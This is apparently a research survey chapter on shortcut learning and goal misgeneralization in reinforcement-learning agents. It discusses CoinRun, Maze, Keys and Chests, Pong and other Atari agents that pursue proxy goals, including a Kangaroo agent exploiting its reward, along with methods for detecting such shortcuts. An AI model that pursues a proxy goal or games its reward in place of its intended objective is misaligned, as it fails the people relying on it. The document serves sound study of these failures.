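Robot datasets often combine recordings from many laboratories, which can create false correlations that none of the individual collections contains. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on it consistently picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different laboratories, and the policies apparently identified the task from the scene.

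Suppose two laboratories record equal amounts of data, with no camera viewpoints or tasks in common. Within each laboratory, the viewpoint says nothing about the task. In the combined data, however, the viewpoint reveals the laboratory, and the laboratory narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link by normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 if each determines the other. In this case it equals

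4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each laboratory, measured as entropy in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per laboratory, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the value falls to 0.33.

The researchers tested this in simulation by training policies on data that paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then testing them with the pairs swapped. The policies relied less on viewpoint when each half of the data had more varied viewpoints or when the halves differed less. But variety helped only if it was independent of the task. When they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on the swapped pairs fell to zero.

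A test with a real robot arm gave similar results. The researchers trained a policy on one instruction from one camera position and a different instruction from another. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, and they rated its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and reduced the rating to 0. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other camera position raised success to 55% and reduced the rating to 0.15.

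All of these policies learned by imitation, so the experiments don't show what reinforcement learning would have changed. In the test with the real arm, however, the robot couldn't move the cameras, so if it had practised only with the two original pairs of instruction and camera position, a policy that ignored the instruction could still have earned the full reward.

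## Which feature a policy learns when several predict the reward

When two features predict the reward equally well, the reward alone doesn't determine which one a policy will use. Classifiers tend to rely on features that are easy to learn and strongly correlated with the label. Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on whether this holds for policies. They trained PPO agents on altered versions of Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels.

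### How often the shortcut has to fail

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

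The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Agents trained with just 2% of such levels missed the coin far less often in the test, and higher percentages helped further. An agent that runs to the right picks up some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often it would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. The coin therefore seems to have influenced its behaviour somewhat, although the agent had never needed to look for it.

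In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images were exceptions, and classifiers trained the ordinary way still misclassified many images in the worst group. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the CoinRun agents improved with fewer exceptions and no deliberate extra weight on them. PPO's advantages may have supplied that weight, because they weight rare failures more heavily than common successes. Langosco and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

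Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when exceptions can be too rare to matter. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best true return by more than C. In the remaining levels, perfect pursuit of the proxy also earns the best true return. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε the shortfall from the best return at which training may stop. All returns lie between 0 and 1. If

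α ≤ ε,

training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC in use. This policy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it would lose at most 0.02 in training and more than 0.45 in use.

The theorem proves that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely, because it does not account for the learner's tendency to pick up some features before others. In CoinRun, an agent that ignored the coin in the exceptional 2% of levels would have lost at most 2% of the reward, yet training still corrected much of the behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose making such levels more common through minimax regret, which trains the agent on the levels where its return falls furthest short of the best possible.

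In the game Maze, agents kept using a shortcut even when it was much more loosely correlated with the reward. The agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese, which Langosco and colleagues at first always put in the upper right corner during training. When they put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and enlarged this region from one experiment to the next. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

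The results in the two games may differ because the agent loses a different amount of reward at each exception. If the cheese is three squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner is already close and loses little by searching nearby. If the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level, an agent that runs to the end loses the whole reward. The frequency of exceptions therefore doesn't fully measure how strong a correlation is for a policy, because the pressure to abandon the shortcut also depends on how much return it loses each time.

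### Colour, shape and chance

In a second version of Maze, location no longer predicted the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The agent appeared to rely more on colour than on shape.

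Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the game shrinks its images before the agent sees them, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. So they redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line.

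The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In the redrawn images, the objects have these values:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel of the image, since yellow appears in both. If it uses only the green channel, it can't detect a red line on a black background, so given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. If the same agent is given a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both and may choose the line, so it seems to prefer shape.

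This explanation fits much of the data but not all of it. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The agents in each experiment differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels, yet some behaved in ways that hardly any others did. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn a meaningful general rule, and expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

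In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes, then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. Agents mostly pursued objects with the same shape as their training goal, and colour had less influence. Of the individual features, the cross shape had the most influence and the colour black the least, possibly because the walls were also black. Brown and Young attribute the effect of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the usual networks for images.

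Both sets of results are compatible with the finding that models learn the easier feature, but neither colour nor shape is easier in general. Which one an individual agent learns depends on how the game draws its objects and partly on chance. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the result for any single agent.

### Goals left over from earlier training

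Brown and Young also trained 96 agents on two goals in succession. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the agent learned much less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that first pursued red crosses and then red pluses would learn less about pluses than one that had started with a different colour and shape.

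Their model of this process needs only ten numbers per agent, one for each colour and shape. It gives an object the value

v = φ · Sw,

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's features, w contains the ten learned numbers, and S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. The probability of reaching the object, rather than nothing, is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training on a goal raises v until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If training runs to completion, it changes w by

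((1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) · Sᵀφ.

The size of the change depends on the shortfall, 1/τ − v. If a familiar feature already gives the new goal some value, less remains for the new feature to gain. Suppose that all features are equally easy, that training on one doesn't affect the others, that all weights start at zero and that 1/τ is 2. Training on red crosses and then red pluses gives these weights:

| Feature | After red crosses | After red pluses |
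|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Plus | 0 | 0.5 |

This agent still values crosses more than pluses, although its latest goal was a plus. Given a blue cross and a blue plus, it would choose the cross about 62% of the time, excluding episodes in which it reaches neither. The same formula covers differences in how easily features are learned. If the entry for shape in S is twice the entry for colour, one stage of training gives shape four-fifths of the goal's value.

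Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained on one goal and found that it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. They see a parallel with gradient starvation, an effect in supervised learning where a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Earlier training can also affect which feature a classifier relies on, but the agents can keep pursuing an old feature after it is no longer rewarded.

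### When the proxy is a step towards the reward

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest, and it earns a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game shows in the top right corner of the screen.

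Unlike a spurious background in an image, a key does lead to reward in training, where each one lets the agent open another chest. The spurious part is the rule that another key is always worth having, which is correct when there are three keys and six chests but wrong for the last three keys when there are six keys and three chests.

PPO can reinforce the collection of keys even though the reward for picking one up is zero. A simple estimate of the advantage compares the value of the situation before and after an action:

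A ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the agent's value estimate is 0.60 before it picks up a key and 0.98 afterwards, because a chest is close by. If picking up the key gives no reward (r = 0) and γ = 0.999, the advantage is about +0.38. The update then makes picking up the key more likely, much as a direct reward would.

An ordinary classifier answers in one step, so unlike a reinforcement-learned agent, it can't come to value an intermediate step for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent learned to pursue keys partly because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. Each chest uses up a key, so the agent must collect at least as many keys as it opens chests. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. They also cite work by Singh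 and colleagues, in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. A proxy that helps an agent learn a difficult task can still mislead it later.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

In CoinRun, PPO's policy (the actor) and its value estimates (the critic) had different faults. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from various stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

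The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent following these estimates would stop there or return after passing through. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. The actor had therefore learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value.

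Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, even though they share a convolutional network. Their tasks also require different information. Moving right was a good choice almost everywhere in training, so the actor could do well without recognizing the end of the level. The critic had to recognize the end to predict when the reward was near. Because the training levels had no space beyond the wall, the actor's rule and the critic's rule both worked and never conflicted during training.

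A standard classifier learns directly from labels. PPO trains an actor using value estimates from a learned critic, so a fault can arise in either one or between them. Langosco and colleagues note that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

### Whether a wrong goal is more than a long shortcut

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy with low reward has misgeneralized its goal if an agent pursuing some reward function R explains its trajectory τ better than a device d, a policy that doesn't optimize anything. The probabilities under these two explanations are

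p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. The weights η(R) and η(d) are how plausible each one is before we observe the trajectory τ. We can use the same calculation to infer which goal the policy seems to pursue, because the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

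The test of the definition used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and each possible goal was to reach one particular square. The devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them, such as a wall or an empty square. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the trajectory more probable.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
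| Reaches the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets its old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The definition separated the wrong goal in the third row from the incompetence in the fourth. But the researchers constructed these trajectories to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the test doesn't show how well the definition would work on trained policies. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents doesn't fit it naturally.

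The result also depends on how the two explanations distribute their probability. If devices could react to their exact position and all such devices were equally plausible, a straight route of ten moves would have a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, because each square on the way requires one particular action out of four. An agent that always takes a shortest route to one of 400 equally plausible squares would produce it with a probability of at least 1 in 400. The route therefore favors the agent explanation, because one destination accounts for all ten moves, even though a device with a long list of reactions could produce exactly the same route.

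In this sense, a wrong goal is a shortcut that lasts many steps and is simpler to describe by a destination than by a list of reactions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly say that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. This description fits the Maze agent better than the CoinRun agent. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall may just have had a habit of moving right. The Maze agent had to take different turns in every new maze to reach the corner, so its destination is a more useful summary of its behaviour.

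Brown and Young provide evidence that such summaries can predict behaviour in new situations. They scored each object separately for each agent, using the method that chess federations use to rate players, and assumed that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The agents had trained with only one object per maze, so their training did not require consistent choices between two.

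This consistency doesn't show that the agents plan or represent a goal internally. Brown and Young's model predicts preferences by adding up values for colour and shape, much as the Waterbirds networks add up their scores for the bird and the background. The agents differ from those networks in that they act competently on the way to the object. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a varied training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail as soon as something changes.

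### How the learner affects the choice

Policies trained on the same reward can learn different features if the network or the training method differs. When many settings of the weights fit the training data, training tends to reach some of them rather than others, even though the objective doesn't explicitly favour them. This is called implicit regularization. Song and colleagues tested for it in policies whose observations mixed useful features with features specific to each level. Adding extra linear layers to a linear policy narrowed the performance gap between training levels and new ones, although the layers don't let the policy compute anything new. Wider and deeper networks also did better on new levels of CoinRun, but in other environments the effect varied with the network's design.

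Networks with more parameters didn't necessarily memorize more. In one test, Song and colleagues showed three convolutional networks only the level-specific part of the observation, so they could succeed only by memorizing levels. The smallest, with about 600,000 parameters, could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A slightly larger network could memorize two but not five, and the largest, with 823,000 parameters, couldn't memorize two. The largest also generalized best in CoinRun. Song and colleagues attribute this to its residual blocks, which let signals skip layers. These results complicate the explanation that large classifiers are prone to shortcuts because they can memorize the exceptions.

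Theory from supervised learning didn't explain these results well. Several standard formulas for estimating a classifier's generalization gap from its weights predicted the gap poorly for the linear policies. Song and colleagues used PPO in their experiments with neural networks and left open whether larger networks would also help off-policy methods such as Q-learning.

Implicit regularization may even harm methods that learn values. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied temporal-difference learning from a fixed dataset. As in DQN, the target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ′(s′, a′), where Q′ is an older copy of the network. If the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the copy's estimate for the next state and action is 0.80, the target is 0.792. The target therefore depends partly on the network's own estimates, whereas in supervised learning it is a fixed label.

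Noise in supervised training tends to favour solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. Kumar and colleagues derive an extra term for temporal-difference learning. If we consider only the last layer and make a simplifying assumption about the noise, training favours low values of

Σ [‖φ(s, a)‖² − γ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′)],

where φ is the list of features that the network computes for a state and action. The first part also appears in supervised learning and keeps the features small. The second part rewards similarity between the features of consecutive steps. If φ(s, a) is (1, 0) and φ(s′, a′) is (0, 1), the expression equals 1. If both are (1, 0), it falls to 0.01. The network thus has an incentive to represent the two steps alike, even if they should lead to different actions.

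The incentive is strongest when the recordings don't contain the next action a′ in the next state s′, because nothing then penalizes large features for that step. Changing φ(s′, a′) to (10, 0) would lower the expression to −8.9. If the recordings did contain that step, the squared length of its feature vector, 100, would be added to the sum and outweigh the gain.

Experiments on two Atari games were consistent with this analysis. The similarity of consecutive features, measured by their dot product, kept growing in Q-learning and in a method that sampled possible next actions. It stayed low when training used only recorded next actions and in supervised regression on observed returns. When Kumar and colleagues continued training from a network that already played well, its performance dropped immediately as the similarity increased.

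The proposed remedy, DR3, adds a penalty for this similarity. Across 17 Atari games, with 1% of the available recordings, it raised the average score during training from 43.7 to 56.9 for one offline method and from 4.0 to 16.5 for another. These results show that a helpful bias in supervised learning can become harmful when a network learns from its own estimates. They don't show whether the bias favours spurious features over core ones, since neither the Atari recordings nor the tests separated the two. They also concern offline learning, so they don't explain why the PPO agents in CoinRun and Maze learned the features they did.

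Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, kept PPO but replaced the neural network with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the sum of the earlier ones. Every tree splits the data by one input feature at a time. In their version, each new tree approximates the policy gradient, the change that would most increase the return, and the algorithm adds a small multiple of that tree to the policy.

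The experiments compared trees with neural networks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent was in a room and was instructed to pick up a red, green or blue ball. A red box was next to the correct ball, next to a wrong one, or absent, and only some of these arrangements occurred in training. The trees did better than the neural networks in every arrangement, including those seen in training, so resistance to a false cue can't be the only reason for their advantage.

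Fuhrer and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to the decision to pick up the ball. In a successful run with the box beside a red target ball, the trees relied most on the target, then on the instruction, and not at all on the box. The neural network relied heavily on the squares around the target, and the instruction counted against the correct action. This is only one decision in one run, but it shows that two learners can succeed with the same reward while using different features.

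In another test, the researchers added an object unrelated to the instruction. The neural networks did worse the more this object resembled the balls. The trees learned the task whatever the object looked like, even though they trained for only 5 million steps and the networks trained for 20 million.

MiniGrid suits trees because its observations list the type and colour of objects directly, so a single split can separate a ball from a box. When Fuhrer and colleagues trained trees and neural networks on the raw memory contents of Atari games, where useful information is spread over many inputs, the trees did worse in most games. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the learner and the form of the observation as well as the feature.

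## Detecting a shortcut in a trained policy

Researchers can find a shortcut in a classifier by sorting labelled test photographs into groups, for example by bird and background, and comparing the classifier's accuracy on each group. The obvious equivalent for a policy is to compare its returns in different kinds of situation, but this is harder to set up and interpret.

### Why accuracy per group doesn't transfer directly

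A single step of a game often has several acceptable actions, unlike a photograph of a waterbird, which has one right label. In the video game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. While the ball is far away, the agent can move up first and down later, or the reverse, and still reach it in time. If testers compared every action with an expert's, they would count harmless differences as errors. They therefore have to look at what happens over many steps and group whole episodes or parts of episodes rather than single inputs.

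Returns also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Suppose the best attainable return is 0.86 in open levels and 0.60 in levels full of obstacles, and an agent gets 0.76 and 0.58. Its return is lower in the obstacle levels, but so is its regret, the best attainable return minus its own, which is 0.02 there and 0.10 in the open levels. Regret is the fairer measure, but testers seldom know the best attainable return outside simple environments.

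The policy also affects which situations the tester sees. Suppose a tester suspects that a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and groups moments of play by the distance between the paddle and the ball. The agent scores by hitting the ball past the opponent, so the two are often far apart just before it wins a point. The agent could therefore do best in the group where the paddle is most misleading, even if it relied on the paddle completely.

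A shortcut may not reduce an agent's reward in the original environment. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained one set of Pong agents with access to the position of the opponent's paddle and another without access to it or to several irrelevant inputs. The first set relied on the opponent's paddle, yet it averaged 17.2 on Pong's scale of −21 to 21, close to the second set's 17.5.

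### How many episodes a tester needs

Testers could simply let the policy run and wait for the spurious feature and the core feature to come apart. Suppose this happens in a fraction f of episodes, independently of one another. The chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

If f is 5%, the share of exceptions in the example of the 100 bird photographs, 59 episodes are enough. If f is 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000.

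A single failure in an episode where the correlation breaks is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a policy without one also fails occasionally. If the correlation breaks in 0.1% of episodes, the tester would need about 30,000 episodes to see 30 such cases. The average return is of little help in detecting the shortcut, since failures this rare barely lower it.

The fraction f depends on the policy as well as the environment. In the Frozen T-Maze without the ice, a trained agent that never leaves its usual path never encounters an exception, so f is zero and running more episodes won't help reveal the shortcut. Testers can make exceptions more common by adding random actions, starting episodes in unusual states or altering the environment. The results can reveal a shortcut, but they no longer indicate how often it would cause failures in ordinary use.

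### Altered environments

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut with agents they had designed to be easy to inspect. Each agent takes a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and calculates relations between them, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that a person can follow. In the state they examined, the tree's move depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

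The agent can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the game makes the paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. In 100,000 frames in which the agent moved at random, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, and Delfosse and colleagues say this may make the paddle the more reliable feature. Classifiers similarly tend to prefer a spurious feature when the core feature is noisier.

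The researchers then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Both the inspectable agents and ordinary neural networks trained with PPO dropped to the level of random play. This is strong evidence that the agents needed to see the opponent, but the networks had not been trained on screens without it, so the unfamiliar image could have contributed to the drop. A second version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball.

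Delfosse and colleagues call the shortcut previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it. In a custom version of Pong, agents did better when they trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only when it was approaching. The paper proposed that the better agents used the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball was, and warned that they would probably generalize poorly.

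*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of test to other Atari games, with more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code couldn't be edited, so the variations work by changing values in the game's memory while it is running. For example, to make the Pong opponent stand still, a program keeps restoring the opponent's previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

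Most of the variations are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty may be to blame, but that explanation doesn't work if the game has become easier. To check the difficulty, the researchers had 128 people play 15 of the games. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. Average scores were higher in the variation than in the original for 13 of the 15 games.

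The table compares the human players with PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines at once. Each cell gives the score in the original game and then in the variation.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stand still | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
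| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Kangaroo, no dangerous monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

In Pong, PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15 when the opponent was made motionless. Four other methods, including DQN, also went from winning to losing, while IMPALA's score hardly changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for IMPALA's better results across the games, such as its smoother policy updates, but didn't test them. The form of the input also mattered, since two versions of PPO that saw simplified images of the objects instead of the full screen still scored 12 against the motionless opponent.

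Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strongest in Pong, where the decision tree had identified a specific misleading feature. In the other games, a drop in score shows that the agent failed to adapt, but not why. The Breakout agent, for example, may simply not have recognized a ball in a new colour, like the models that did worse on red playing cards.

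In the game Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more reward in the long run. An agent that learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys was doing what the reward favoured. Without the monkeys it scored nothing, perhaps because it had never needed to learn to climb. The fault may lie in the reward rather than in a spurious correlation.

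The results in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, also depend on exactly how the game was changed. PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 when the cars stood still at the edge, but fell to 7.6 in the other version with motionless cars. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11 in the first version and 35 in the second. A tester who tried only one of these versions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

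The comparison with people is also weakened because the participants always played the variation last and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. Part of the human improvement may therefore come from practice. Letting the agents train briefly on each variation would make the comparison fairer, but it would no longer measure how they first respond to a change.

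A tester needs to suspect a particular feature before designing a test such as the motionless opponent. Testing many variations can also uncover failures nobody expected, but someone still has to find out which feature caused each one.

### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes one feature, keeps the rest fixed and measures how the policy's output changes. The policy doesn't have to play a full episode, so the test can find a shortcut that has not yet reduced reward. Suau and colleagues ran this test by switching the signal's colour in the Frozen T-Maze and the key variable in Key2Door.

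If u is the core feature and v the suspected spurious feature, one way to measure the effect of changing v to v′ is

D = ½ Σ |π(a | u, v) − π(a | u, v′)|,

where the sum runs over all actions a. D is 0 if the action probabilities stay the same and 1 if the policy switches completely to other actions. A policy without a shortcut has a D of 0 for every spurious feature.

Suppose the ball in Pong is above the agent's paddle and the tester moves the opponent's paddle from the height of the ball to the bottom of the screen. The agent's probability of moving up falls from 0.90 to 0.20, its probability of moving down rises from 0.05 to 0.70, and its probability of staying still rises from 0.05 to 0.10. D is then ½ × (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.05) = 0.70, so the agent relies heavily on the opponent's paddle in this state. To see how much the agent uses the ball, the tester can move the ball and keep the opponent's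 paddle fixed.

The size of D does not reliably show how much the shortcut matters over an episode. If changing the feature adds one percentage point to the probability of a fatal action at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of taking that action at least once in 100 steps. A much larger change may be harmless if the agent can correct its mistake at the next step. Testers therefore also need to run the policy from the altered state and compare the returns.

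A D of 0 can also be misleading. An agent may rely on either of two spurious features and still act the same way when the tester changes only one of them. The tester would have to change both at once to find the shortcut. With 20 two-valued features, there are 20 single changes to test, but 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of values.

A more fundamental problem is that the altered state may be impossible in the original environment. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stays close to the height of the ball for most of the game, so an image with the two at very different heights may be unlike almost anything in training. If the agent responds strangely, it may rely on the opponent's paddle, or it may just be reacting to an unfamiliar image.

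Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish three kinds of change that affect how well such a test works. A distortion alters pixels without altering the state of the game, such as by adding noise. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study, such as by reflecting the whole scene. A fat-hand change unintentionally alters other relevant things. For example, teleporting the agent to test whether it uses its location also changes its distance from every enemy.

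One recommended test is to change the state of the game and let the game draw the new picture. All the objects then look normal, but the state may still be one that the game's rules never produce. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so any test that separates the two must use a level that training could not have produced. A partial solution is to make a similarly unusual change to something else, such as a decorative object, and check that the agent responds much less to it than to the original change.

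Testers need to suspect a particular feature in advance more for counterfactual tests than for the other methods, since they have to choose which feature to change and what value to give it.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small region, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the picture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used such maps to study whether agents made decisions for the right or wrong reasons, and found that the maps also helped non-experts reason about the agents.

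The main advantage of these maps is that testers can make them without suspecting any feature in advance. But they can easily mislead, as the Pong agents show. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made of PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a good player. A map can show that a region affects the output, but not how the network uses it. An agent that aims past its opponent and one that uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height could have very similar maps.

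In 11 papers on reinforcement learning, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations in Atari games that they could alter freely. The first concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the bricks from behind. A saliency map of a trained agent strongly highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became more salient on the right and less salient on the left, and the original pattern didn't return when they also moved the ball and paddle to the left.

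The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not only its presence. However, the researchers measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. A network that recognizes tunnels separately in each part of the screen could aim at all of them and still produce uneven saliency maps. The result refutes the inference from the map more clearly than it refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels.

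The second explanation concerned Amidar, where the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The score isn't part of the task, but the game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route could use the score to tell how far it has got. Atrey and colleagues kept the displayed score constant, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, usually because it died earlier. But the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game.

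The saliency map highlighted a feature that affected the agent's behaviour, so it was useful for raising suspicion. But it hardly helped predict how much each change would harm the agent. Across the experiments with the displayed score, correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues expected enemies in Amidar to become more salient as they came closer, because watching the saliency maps had given them that impression. When they moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04. People can thus see patterns in saliency maps that measurements don't confirm. The researchers conclude that the maps are suitable for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations on their own.

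### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study what a network's layers represent. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) does this for a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. It groups the activations of a middle layer into a small number of features and examines which parts of the game activate each one. Some features respond to recognizable objects such as coins, enemies or buzzsaws. The paper then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the agent's value estimate, which in this game is roughly its predicted chance of reaching the coin.

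One way to find a policy's mistakes is to search for steps with an unusually high or low estimated advantage, which indicates that something unexpected happened or that the agent's expectations were wrong. This search doesn't require suspecting a particular mistake beforehand. In one case, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own character for a buzzsaw.

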